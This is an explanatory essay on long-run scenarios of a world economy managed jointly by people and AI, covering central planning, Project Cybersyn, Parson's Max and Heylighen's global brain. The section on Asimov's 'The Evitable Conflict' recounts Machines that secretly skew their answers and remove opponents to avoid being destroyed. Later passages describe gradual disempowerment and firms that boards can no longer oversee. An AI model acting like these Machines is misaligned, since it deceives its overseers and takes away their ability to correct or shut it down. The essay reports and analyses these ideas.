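# Long-run scenarios of a world managed jointly by people and AI, and what they mean for human work

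## What it would mean for people and machines to manage the world together

A global management system is a worldwide arrangement in which people, institutions and AI systems together make and carry out most large economic and public decisions, such as how much steel to produce, where to build a hospital and what tax to charge. No such system exists, but writers have described versions of it since the late 1940s, usually under other names. They disagree about whether it would be a relief or a disaster.

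A jointly managed world has three defining features. The joint management reaches most of the world economy, though it need not have one government or one computer at the top. People and machines both contribute to its decisions, which would stop or get much worse if either dropped out. And most people work inside it. The last feature is a contestable assumption. In a 2050 scenario from the Millennium Project, a futures research network, four billion of the world's six billion workers have jobs or work for themselves, but other scenarios end with almost nobody in work.

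A global management system differs from a sudden AI takeover, which is usually imagined as AI systems outmanoeuvring people and seizing control within a short time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts this older scenario with newer ones in which people lose influence bit by bit. A global management system is closer to the gradual kind, because it would grow out of purchases, contracts and laws that somebody wanted at the time. It need not end in a loss of influence, and whether it would is a large part of the argument. People might even choose it openly. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *2040 could see a graceful handoff to a nearly mythical world* imagined serious discussion by 2040 of handing a "chaotic human-run world" over to AI.

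AI that only advises also falls short of the definition. A minister who reads an AI forecast and then makes up her own mind is using a tool. But the line between advising and managing is not sharp. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes politicians who still formally make the decisions but look to AI systems for what to pass, how to draft it and even what the existing law is. Whether the AI is only advising in practice depends on how often the politicians depart from its proposals, and on whether they could tell when they should.

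International regulation of AI, such as a treaty that obliges companies to test new models, is also different from a global management system, which would use AI to govern steel, wheat and hospital beds. The world could have either one without the other.

### Agents, delegation and decision rights

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as email, software or a bank card. Suppose a hospital uses one to keep its operating theatres stocked with surgical gloves. The agent checks stock levels, writes to suppliers, compares their quotes and prepares an order. If a purchasing officer approves every order, the agent is still an adviser. Delegation means letting an AI system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one, as when the hospital lets orders below a certain sum go straight through.

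The hospital has given the agent a decision right, which is the authority to choose how to use an asset, a budget or a person's working time. Decision rights can be separate from ownership. The hospital still owns its money and its board can take the authority back, but the agent picks the supplier day to day. If the board adds the staff rota to the agent's job, the agent also has decision rights over nurses' hours.

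Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what the people it is meant to serve want. Kulveit and colleagues deliberately use the word for both. An AI agent told to cut a hospital's costs might buy gloves that tear, in which case the agent is misaligned. Or it might do exactly what the hospital's managers ask while they pursue revenue at the patients' expense. Fixing the agent would not change the managers' aims, and it may make things worse by helping them get what they want more efficiently. A society could likewise drift away from what people want even if every AI system in it followed its instructions.

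The labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. In the United States it has stayed near 60% for more than a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. If the hospital replaces its purchasing officer with software, part of the officer's salary becomes profit at the software company, and the labour share falls a little. It can also fall while everybody keeps a job, if pay grows more slowly than output. So even if most people work inside the system, as assumed, we don't know how much of its output they would get.

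The glove-buying agent is plausible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete about half the time is growing quickly, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. But unlike running a ministry, those are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked.

### The machine to govern

The idea of a governing machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, the newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, who wrote about a coming "machine à gouverner" (governing machine). In *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had just set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. The historian Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls Dubarle's article the first exposition of that science. *Règne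 machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the French text.

Dubarle reasoned from machines that already existed or soon would. Anti-aircraft predictors estimated where a pilot who knew he was under fire would fly next, so a machine could forecast human behaviour, at least as a matter of probabilities. A chess machine could pick a good move, so a machine could also choose. Why not, then, a machine that collects figures on production and markets and works out what people will probably do? And why not a state apparatus covering every political decision, whether for many states or for a "gouvernement unique de la planète", a single government of the planet? (The English version that Wiener later printed has "human government" here, which loses the point.)

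He then borrowed from John von Neumann's theory of games, the mathematics of players whose best moves depend on one another's. He treated public life as such a game. A state with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of it and the only coordinator of everyone's separate decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state would not need violence from outside the game to impose that choice.

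Dubarle thought the machine was limited less by the volume of data than by the instability of prediction. People react to results, and their reactions change the rules of the game; the opinion polls had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. As far as he could judge, forecasts would be stable only if the mass of players were unaware enough for informed players to exploit them, or had enough goodwill to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he gave no derivation, and it reads better as a political conjecture. This conclusion led him to fear a huge world state in which deliberate injustice was the condition for the "statistical" happiness of the masses.

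In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950 and revised in 1954, Wiener quoted the article at length but saw a different danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger was that it might "be used by a human being or a block of human beings" to tighten their hold on the rest, or that leaders might govern by methods so indifferent to human possibility that they might as well have come from a machine. Wiener thought both sides of the Cold War already had a governing machine of sorts, a mechanical technique that groups of policymakers followed. He also regarded government offices, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood whenever they used people as cogs.

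Half of this argument still holds, because any global management system would consist largely of organisations, and asking who controls them is at least as sensible as asking what goals the computers pursue. The reassurance is out of date. Wiener credited the machines of his day with less than a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposive behaviour, a figure that is too low for an agent that carries out a long task by itself. He did foresee this change, and warned that a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, while one that can learn need not make the decisions we would have made, or even ones we could accept.

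### Asimov's Machines

The fullest early picture of people and machines managing the world together is a short story, Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict*, published in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and as the last story in the collection *I, Robot* (1950). By 2052 in the story, four giant calculating Machines, one for each Region of the Earth, direct the world economy, and war, famine and unemployment have ended. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator (who may himself be a robot), explains that ownership of factories has become "obsolescent". Owners keep their title but can use their factories only as the Machines direct.

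Yet nobody has to obey the Machines. People follow their answers because the answers are good, so formally the AI only advises. But nobody can check those answers, because engineers used one artificial brain to help design a more complicated one, and repeated the step ten times, until the result had gone "beyond the possibility of detailed human control".

Small things have started to go wrong: a steel surplus of 20,000 tons, a canal two months late, layoffs at a food plant in Tientsin. Byerley tours the Regions, and his four deputies give him four different accounts of who is in charge. In the East, Ching says that his own job is largely a sinecure and the Machine does all the work. In the Tropics, Ngoma calls it a labour-saving device that his people could do without. Madame Szegeczowska in Europe remarks that not much is expected of her. Mackenzie, in the North, insists that the Machine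 is only a tool, and gives the example of cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They cannot explain how they do it, so there is nothing to feed the Machine. (An economist writing for AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, goes much further and doubts that any planner could obtain the data it needed.)

Ordinary people in Asimov's world still work, but they have to take the jobs the system has available. When vats close at Tientsin, workers who don't want to change trades have to move to a new plant in Ceylon. Another plant fails after a more efficient competitor opens in the same city, and its manager takes a job there as an engineer, with less pay and responsibility. Ching says he is "not actually suffering".

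Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who hate being "the Machine's office-boy". The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines are causing the faults on purpose. They already correct for disobedience. Each time an executive departs from an answer, the Machine records by how much and skews the next answer so that the executive's disobedience leads to the right result. The Machines use the faults to remove their opponents from their posts, gently, because they have concluded that their own destruction would harm humanity. Byerley objects that mankind has then "lost its own say in its future", and Calvin replies that it never had any.

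Calvin admits that she is guessing, and she is comfortable with the guess because she assumes that the Machines do not err and that they want what is good for humanity. Byerley cannot test either assumption. The plot also needs the Machines to foresee how each opponent will react, which is the kind of prediction Dubarle thought might be impossible. Asimov could make the opposition harmless only by giving the Machines this near-perfect foresight. This matters for judging later scenarios, since Jedlička complains that recent accounts of gradual change show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

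### Four families of scenario

Later scenarios differ mainly in who has the decision rights, and most of them fall into one of four families.

In the first family of scenarios, a single AI system, or a few that share their data as Asimov's Machines do, plans the economy, setting production and allocating resources for everyone. *Max* (Parson, 2020) works through a modern version as a thought experiment. Chile's Project Cybersyn was a modest national forerunner, attempted in the early 1970s, in which people made the decisions.

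A network without a centre has no planner. Large numbers of people and programs respond to what others have left online, much as Wikipedia's editors improve one another's articles, and their combined contributions produce order. Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, expects the web to develop in this way into a "global brain".

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies hand management to software because their rivals have done so, and then trade more and more with each other. Critch calls the result a production web, in which even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

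States can also hand functions such as administration, policing or the drafting of laws to AI one at a time, each for a respectable reason like cost or rivalry with other states, while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as part of what they call gradual disempowerment. They worry that a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes has less reason to listen to them.

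| Scenario family | Who decides | What people do | Who could change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planner | One AI system or a few, with officials passing on the results | Work where the plan has room for them; supply judgement the planner lacks | Whoever can reprogram the planner or switch it off, if anyone still can |
| Network without a centre | Nobody in particular; many small choices add up | Contribute and correct, alongside programs | Large groups of users, or the owners of the main platforms |
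| Competing automated firms | Management software in each firm, under pressure from rivals | At first, work under the software; later, mostly consume | Governments acting together, since a firm that slows down alone loses business |
| States that hand over functions | AI systems inside public bodies, with politicians formally in charge | Vote, and fill a shrinking number of public posts | Voters and legislatures, while officials can still do the work themselves |

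Not all of these scenarios stay within the definition. In Critch's story, software and robots replace all the human workers at most production web companies within a few years, after which people and machines no longer manage anything jointly. A government that hands over enough functions could reach the same point more slowly. Both families of scenarios are therefore relevant to how joint management might end, as well as how it might begin. The families can also mix. For example, a state might run its budget on software rented from automated firms. Its voters could then replace the government and still find that nobody in the new one knew how to change the budget.

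## Whether one centre could plan a world economy

Central planning means setting an economy's production or prices from one centre instead of leaving them to markets. The planner has to find out what people want and what factories can make, work out who should make what, and then get them to do it. Soviet planners tried this and got shortages of some goods and wasteful surpluses of others. If they failed for lack of computing power, AI might succeed where they didn't, perhaps for the whole world. But economists were arguing about planning before there were electronic computers, and some of their objections have little to do with computing power.

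### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not run an economy efficiently. If the state owns every machine and every mine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between steel and concrete for a bridge would know how many tonnes of each it would take, but not which the rest of the economy could more easily spare.

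The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find usable prices by trial and error. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebook *Planned Economies* (2021) describes the procedure. The planning board proposes prices, and firms answer with what they would buy and produce at those prices. If firms want 120,000 tonnes of steel at $500 a tonne and the mills offer 100,000, the board raises the price and asks again until the two figures match. Lange left labour and consumer goods to ordinary markets, so even his board would not have run the whole economy.

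Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* makes two easily confused objections to central planning, which *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) separates. His knowledge objection is that much of what a planner needs to know never reaches the centre. Some of it is local and soon out of date, such as which lorry will be driving home half empty tonight. Some is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and may be unable to state it, like the touch of Asimov's cotton buyers. His capacity objection is that even if all this knowledge reached the centre, nobody there could take it in. He wrote that the problem was to use resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind".

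Faster computers remove only the objection about computing capacity. Lange argued in his last contribution, published posthumously in 1967, that computers had made the planner's task feasible and even easy. But a faster computer doesn't help with the half-empty lorry if nobody has reported it, or with false figures. A mill manager who expects next year's quota to depend on the capacity she reports has good reason to report too little. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi (2012) says he knows of no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to the planners.

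### Project Cybersyn

Starting in 1971, Chile tried to get better data to the centre with the equipment of the time. By the end of that year, Salvador Allende's elected socialist government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to running companies. Beer arrived that November.

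The national computer centre could offer Beer time on only one of its four mainframes, but the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that an earlier government had bought but never installed. Beer's design used both. Factories would send typed figures to Santiago by telex every day, and a program called Cyberstride would check each figure against its normal range and estimate whether an odd one was a blip or the start of a trend. Officials could then attend to the industries in trouble and leave the others alone. The design also included CHECO, an economic simulator for trying out policies, and an operations room with wall screens.

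The telex network was tested in October 1972, when truck owners held a national strike meant to bring the economy to a halt. The government extended the network along the length of the country and used it to find out which roads were open, where its trucks were and who needed fuel. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits the network with helping the government survive. Shalizi, in his notes on *Project Cybersyn*, agrees that it was useful but finds no sign that the people coordinating the trucks used Cyberstride, the operations room or any cybernetic principle. In his view, the network's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record.

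Edwards (2026) tried to measure the effect in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*. The strike cut Chile's industrial output by about 9%. Edwards used a model of twenty sectors to predict how badly each would suffer from the loss of trucks, then compared the predictions with what happened. The four sectors the government prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. This is weak evidence, because if the priority labels were assigned at random, a gap this large between priority and other sectors would appear about one time in ten. The priority sectors also tended to have state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so the telex machines may explain only part of the difference. In food and beverages, where coordination was most needed, priority made no measurable difference.

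Chile never finished the rest of the system, as MIT's summary of Medina's book on the project notes. According to *Project Cybersyn*, an essay in the newsletter Magis, nobody linked the telex network to Cyberstride, so staff copied the figures into the mainframe by hand, and CHECO was never complete enough for serious estimates. Allende visited a prototype of the operations room. Flores came to think the system could do little about inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of a coup, and the coup came on 11 September 1973. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project a "masterful branding effort", which seems a fair description of the operations room's swivel chairs but not of the telex machines.

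Beer's answer to Hayek's point about knowledge was to have workers build the models of their own factories, because nobody was better qualified than "the man whose life is spent working in it". The project ended before anyone could find out how much of the workers' knowledge a model could capture. Cybersyn monitored production but never worked out a plan for the economy, so it provides no evidence on whether a computer could do so.

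### How long a plan takes to compute

If the centre had complete and honest data, it might look for the best plan using linear programming, a method pioneered by the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich. The planner gives each product a value, lists the limits on cloth, labour, machine time and other resources, and searches for the combination of outputs with the highest total value within those limits. "Linear" means everything is proportional, so the ten-thousandth towel takes as much cloth as the first.

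Shalizi asks how many steps the search needs. For the best algorithms he knew of in 2012, the guaranteed number of arithmetic operations was proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε),

where n is the number of quantities to decide, m the number of limits and ε the error that the planner will tolerate. If the limits multiply along with the quantities, the work grows as n to the power 3.5. Doubling the number of quantities then multiplies the work by about 11, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 30 billion.

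A plan for the Soviet economy becomes much harder to compute once it accounts for where goods are. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in 1983 at 12 million, and in 2012 good commercial software could solve a problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities, and one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

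These figures depend heavily on the exponent:

| Growth in the number of quantities | Extra work if the exponent is 3.5 | If it is 2.5 | If it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 times | 6 times | 4 times |
| 10 times | 3,200 times | 320 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 30 billion times | 30 million times | 1 million times |

With an exponent of 2.5, the thousand years would shrink to one. The exponent of 3.5 is also a worst-case bound for all linear problems, and real economies may be easier to plan. Shalizi considers this possibility but doubts that it would help much. A planner could save enormous amounts of time if the economy split into independent parts, but every industry needs labour, so they all compete for the same workers. The planner could still ignore some of the links and give each part its own processor. Each processor would then behave very much like a firm, and the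 processors would need something like prices to coordinate.

Accepting a rougher plan saves little work. The work depends on the logarithm of the error, so tolerating an error of one part in a thousand instead of one in a million only halves it. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, suspects that finding any plan that meets an acceptable standard would be no easier, since a planner could repeatedly raise the standard until the plan was nearly optimal.

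Faster computers and better algorithms help more. At an exponent of 3.5, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about seven times as many quantities in the same time, but speed has sometimes improved by far more than a thousand times. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel observed that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Another gain of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes. Even with that gain, however, a plan that had to distinguish a million places and dates instead of a thousand would take more than 700,000 years to compute. So there is a limit, but it depends on how much detail the plan needs, and Shalizi himself describes the difficulty as one of scale, not principle.

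The computer scientist Paul Cockshott, who favours planning, has argued that the calculation is fast even for a whole economy. His 1990 method works out the inputs needed for a given list of outputs, and the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of products, provided each product needs few direct inputs. Shalizi accepts the arithmetic but thinks it solves the wrong problem. Adding up the cotton needed for a million sheets is easy, but choosing between sheets and towels, or between cotton and polyester, is hard because each choice changes what is left for everything else.

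Fixed costs make planning even harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries one passenger or two hundred, so its costs aren't proportional to the number of passengers, and no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Lange's scheme of setting prices doesn't avoid the difficulty, because as far as anyone knew in 2012, computing the right prices was as hard as computing the plan.

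Shalizi grants that markets don't find the best plan under these conditions either. That weakens his argument as a case against planning in general, because a planner would only have to do better than actual markets, with their monopolies and waste, and nobody knows how much computing that would take. Shalizi concludes, fairly moderately, that companies plan all the time and will be able to plan on a larger scale as computing power grows. Companies also have an advantage over a planner for everybody, because they can use profit as the measure to maximise.

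### Headquarters and the local manager

Shalizi takes the data as given, whereas Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to decision rights when AI makes data easier to collect. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain, and ask who should own the cafés. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything. For example, a contract can't specify how much effort a manager should put into learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat, so she will make the effort only if she expects to gain from it.

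A manager's gain depends on how the three parties divide the proceeds. The model uses the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory that credits each party with what it adds when it joins the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join. In half of those orders a manager joins before headquarters and is credited only with what she could earn without it. Her share therefore depends heavily on her fallback, meaning what she could do alone.

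The outcome then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and it is at least 1. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of her effort's value that she could still get without headquarters, and it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that one more day spent learning local tastes is worth $60 when a manager and headquarters run her café together, and that α is 0.2. If she owns the café, her share includes a sixth of the $60, which is $10, plus half of the $12 that she could make alone, which is $6. That comes to $16. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has no fallback, but the $60 rises to λ times $60, and her sixth is $10 times λ. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is above 1.6. (She also gets a third of what her day adds to the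 whole business, which is the same in both cases.)

The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever the condition holds. Central ownership can also produce more when the condition fails, if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

The result reverses if the manager's knowledge is inalienable, meaning that only she can hold it. Each café is then worthless without its own manager, so when headquarters bargains with one manager alone, owning the second café adds nothing. The multiplier λ drops out, and her share under central ownership falls to $10, compared with $16 if she owns the café. Local ownership is then better however large the gains from coordination might have been, which restates Hayek's objection about knowledge as a theorem about incentives.

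AI could make such knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper archives into searchable records and find patterns that no person has noticed. Most relevant to Hayek, it can learn from examples what experts cannot explain. A system trained on enough bales of cotton and the grades experienced buyers gave them might learn to grade cotton even if no buyer had ever stated the rule. It would need some substitute for the buyers' sense of touch. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart's head office can now see from sales data which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, which only the shopkeeper used to know. Headquarters can then own both the café and the knowledge, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again.

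They treat Hayek's objection about capacity separately. If a chain has N cafés and headquarters can process information about only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a hundred cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 to favour the centre if headquarters can track fifty of them, but only about 1.2 if it can track all hundred. AI that lets headquarters track more cafés therefore helps the centre even if it makes no new kind of knowledge transferable.

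The early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and head-office managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the equivalent figure has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow larger.

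Only the two company stories are about decision rights. A chain can take over half the market and still let its store managers choose their stock, so market share is at best indirect evidence of who makes the decisions. Most of the trends also began well before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that the past may not predict what more powerful AI will do, and they propose testing whether firms that adopt AI then take decisions away from local managers.

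Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favour local decisions. People still do better than machines at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases on which there is little data. A message from Earth takes between about 4 and 21 minutes to reach Mars, and the reply takes as long again, so a rover there has to act by itself. On Earth, signal delay matters for fast trading and for drones, but hardly for wheat. Laws may require a human judge or pilot, and people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy as AI improves, although they allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

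The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. In a real franchise, he argues, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes the knowledge at headquarters transferable, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also points out that people have taken up generative AI quickly, with 40% of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024.

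In the model, Goldfarb's café owner has a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could favour local ownership in this way, but they expect central ownership to prevail wherever local decisions depend strongly on one another. The two sides disagree about whether AI raises the value of coordination faster than it increases what people can do alone, and neither has measured this. Goldfarb's argument also requires several competing AI suppliers, or open models, because a café owner who relies on a single company's AI may not be very independent.

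Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. That seems right, because Walmart's planners buy at prices that other companies helped to set, and their mistakes show up as sales lost to rivals. A headquarters for the whole world would have no outside companies to help set prices and no rivals to lose sales to.

### Parson's Max

A planner with all the data and a finished plan would still have to get people to carry it out. Parson isolates this problem by assuming that Max, the AI in his thought experiment, has unlimited computing power, though it still has to obtain its data. He also assumes that people choose what to consume, goods remain scarce, and firms still exist, run by people or other AI systems.

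Suppose a fertiliser pollutes a river. The first bag is worth about $100 to its buyer, and each further bag is worth $1 less. The first bag costs about $20 to make, and each further one costs $1 more. An ordinary market sells 40 bags at $60 each. Every bag also does $20 of damage to the river, which neither the buyer nor the seller pays for, and economists call this side effect an externality. The fortieth bag is worth $60 but costs $80 once the damage is included, so it would be better not to make it. The right number is 30, because the thirtieth bag is worth $70, which equals the $50 it costs to make plus the $20 of damage.

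The simplest version of Max, which Parson calls Quantity Max, works like a Soviet planner and orders the factory to make 30 bags. Max has unlimited computing power, so the number is right, but the manager can still fill some of the bags with sand, sell part of the raw material on the side or make the staff work in misery, as long as Max cannot see it. Max could issue more detailed instructions, but instructions that covered everything would make the manager unnecessary. Parson concludes that quotas fail because managers have interests of their own and know things that the planner doesn't.

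Price Max instead sets prices, as Lange proposed, and lets firms keep at least part of their profits. The manager now has a reason to waste less material and to sell bags that customers will buy again. This removes many, but not all, of the incentive problems. But to find the right prices for the fertiliser, $70 for the buyer and $50 for the maker, Price Max needs data on what every bag is worth and what it costs to make, and the same data for every other product. Parson thinks that such data may now exist for much of production, since large companies already use it to run their operations. He still calls data "the weakest and most troublesome link". He hopes that better sensors and rewards for honest reporting can help manage the problem of tacit knowledge, but admits that this is open to dispute.

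Pigovian Max, the version he prefers, is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harmful side effects. Buyers and sellers agree on prices as they do today, and Max adds a tax or a subsidy to each transaction. It taxes the fertiliser at $20 a bag. Buyers then pay $70, makers keep $50 and sales fall to 30 bags, the result the other two versions were meant to produce. The tax raises $600, and society saves $100 because the ten bags no longer sold would have cost that much more than they were worth. A product with good side effects, such as a vaccine, would get a subsidy instead.

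In this example Max needed to know only the damage per bag, but its estimate has to be about right. If Max put the damage at $40, sales would fall to 20 bags and society would lose $100 worth of useful fertiliser, as much as it had lost without any tax. Parson calls today's estimates of environmental harm crude and is confident that Max could improve on them. Max could not leave the inner workings of the market entirely alone, because it would also have to look for monopoly profits and tax them away, and check whether either side of a deal had hidden something from the other.

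Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects that planners of this kind overlook the role of property, prices and profit in producing the information they rely on. The objection is strong against Quantity Max, but Pigovian Max keeps all three. The remaining worry is about behaviour. Parson himself notes that people who expect Max to adjust every deal may bargain less hard, or may rig the first price to get a better adjustment. The profit on a successful new product can also look very much like a monopoly profit, and if Max taxed it away, fewer people would take the risk of inventing new products.

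Parson takes innovation seriously, because earlier planned economies had a reputation for being dull and rigid. Max could offer slightly better prices for unusual products, watch what sells and suggest gaps in the market to firms. For larger inventions, it could pay inventors prizes or wages, or do the research itself. Parson worries that an AI that invented easily and constantly might discourage people from trying to invent things, and notes that some social change starts with people who are frustrated at not getting what they want.

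He assumes that some people still work, but far fewer than today. Wages could then no longer be the main way to distribute income, and he leaves open what would replace them. The replacement would have to make life without a job acceptable, and he expects this to transform workers' lives. Employers could still give orders and dismiss people, but they could not make a job much worse than not having one. Pigovian Max would leave wages to bargaining, while Price Max would set them. If firms disappeared and people worked directly for Max, it would steer them through the prices it offered for each task.

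Parson rejects Quantity Max outright, partly because it might have to force people into particular jobs. He considers Pigovian Max compatible with a liberal democracy because its form resembles a sales tax, but he sees a danger in setting a separate price for each person. Max could charge poor buyers less and pay poor sellers more, which many people would welcome. It could also tax a firm for making its workers unhappy. But it could charge people more for having an unpopular religion or a bad temper, and Parson warns that it could become an "individualized tyranny" without forbidding anything. Anyone who influenced Max's goals would share this power.

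Every version of Max also needs exclusive authority over the trade it manages. If one country taxed the fertiliser and its neighbour didn't, buyers would get it across the border, so Parson would have Max apply the same adjustments to imports. A worldwide Max would avoid this problem, but governments everywhere would have to accept one estimate of what a damaged river is worth, and they have not done so for the damage from carbon dioxide.

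## How a worldwide system could coordinate without a centre

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, uses the term "global brain" for the network of the world's people, computers, stored knowledge and communication links. He thinks this network already does some of what a brain does, such as solving problems and learning new connections, and that "no individual, organization or machine is in control" of it. Unlike Parson's Max, a global brain would not need governments to accept its authority, because nobody would run it.

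In 1938 H. G. Wells called for a "world brain", an encyclopaedia that a large permanent staff would keep up to date. The newer version has no staff or editor, so it needs another way to get people working on the right things.

### Control without a controller

*The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) compares society with an animal's body and divides information processing into functions that both must perform. The table's last column lists jobs that Heylighen thought computer networks could take over or were already starting to.

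| Function | In an animal | In society | On the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Eyes, ears, skin | Reporters, scientists, pollsters, satellites | Webcams, counters, keyboards |
| Interpreting | Perception | Experts, politicians, public opinion | Programs that look for patterns in customers' orders |
| Deciding | Higher brain functions | Governments, markets, voters | Programs that compare prices or rank sources |
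| Acting | Nerves that drive muscles | Ministers, managers, engineers, drivers | Programs that order goods or steer robot arms |

Heylighen defines a control system as one that compares what it perceives with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a body does when it shivers in the cold. No one has to be in charge, so a market can control the supply of copper. If a mine floods, copper becomes scarce and its price rises, so other mines find it worthwhile to dig more, and the price falls again. Hayek had already described prices as a way to use scattered knowledge. Heylighen adds that the whole loop has a goal, which is to satisfy demand, although none of the mine owners has to share it. But demand here means what people can pay for, so someone with no money has no influence on the goal, however badly she needs copper pipes.

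### Traces, links and new levels

Much of what people do for one another has no price, so the global brain would rely on other mechanisms to coordinate it. The simplest is stigmergy, a concept that the French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed in 1959 to explain how insects coordinate. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) defines it as a process in which work leaves a trace in the environment that stimulates more work, by the same insect or another one. A termite drops its grain of soil where grains have already piled up, which makes the pile more attractive to the next termite. An ant that finds food strengthens its scent trail on the way home, and other ants prefer the stronger trails.

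Wikipedia works in much the same way, according to Heylighen's February 2026 essay *Stigmergy*. A reader notices a mistake or a gap in an article and fixes it. The next reader sees the new version and may correct it again. Nobody assigned them the task, and they need never meet. To show what happens without stigmergy, Heylighen tells a joke about two park workers, one digging holes and the other filling them in, because the man who plants the trees hasn't turned up that day. Workers who responded to the state of the ground instead of following a plan would have stopped at the first empty hole.

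Stigmergy avoids part of Hayek's objection about knowledge, because people can act on what they know without reporting it to a planner. It works less well when people want different things. One reader of the essay asked whether it could solve the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating, although both would be better off if neither did. Ants in a colony have a common interest, but two editors who disagree about a border can undo each other's work for years, with each edit prompting the next. Heylighen's partial answer is that people lose nothing by sharing what they know and may gain a reputation or useful feedback. This applies much better to encyclopaedias and software than to hospital beds, which only one patient can use at a time.

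A second mechanism strengthens links that people use. In the brain, neurons that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected, which is known as Hebb's rule. In the 1990s Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that would do the same for web pages. Suppose many readers of a page about back pain go on to one about office chairs, and from there to one about exercises. Without the readers doing anything extra, the program strengthens both links and eventually adds a direct one from back pain to exercises, while links that nobody follows fade away. Another program can then answer vague questions by starting from several ideas at once and following the strongest links outwards. In a prototype, "building", "work" and "paper" led to "office".

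Somebody still has to write the rule for which kinds of use count. The original proposal was to strengthen links between pages that people had read attentively. Social media companies also learn from what their users do, but the philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that they show people as much emotional material as possible because it keeps them on the platform longer. A network that learns from attentive reading could end up with very different links from one that learns from time spent online, even if the two use very similar software.

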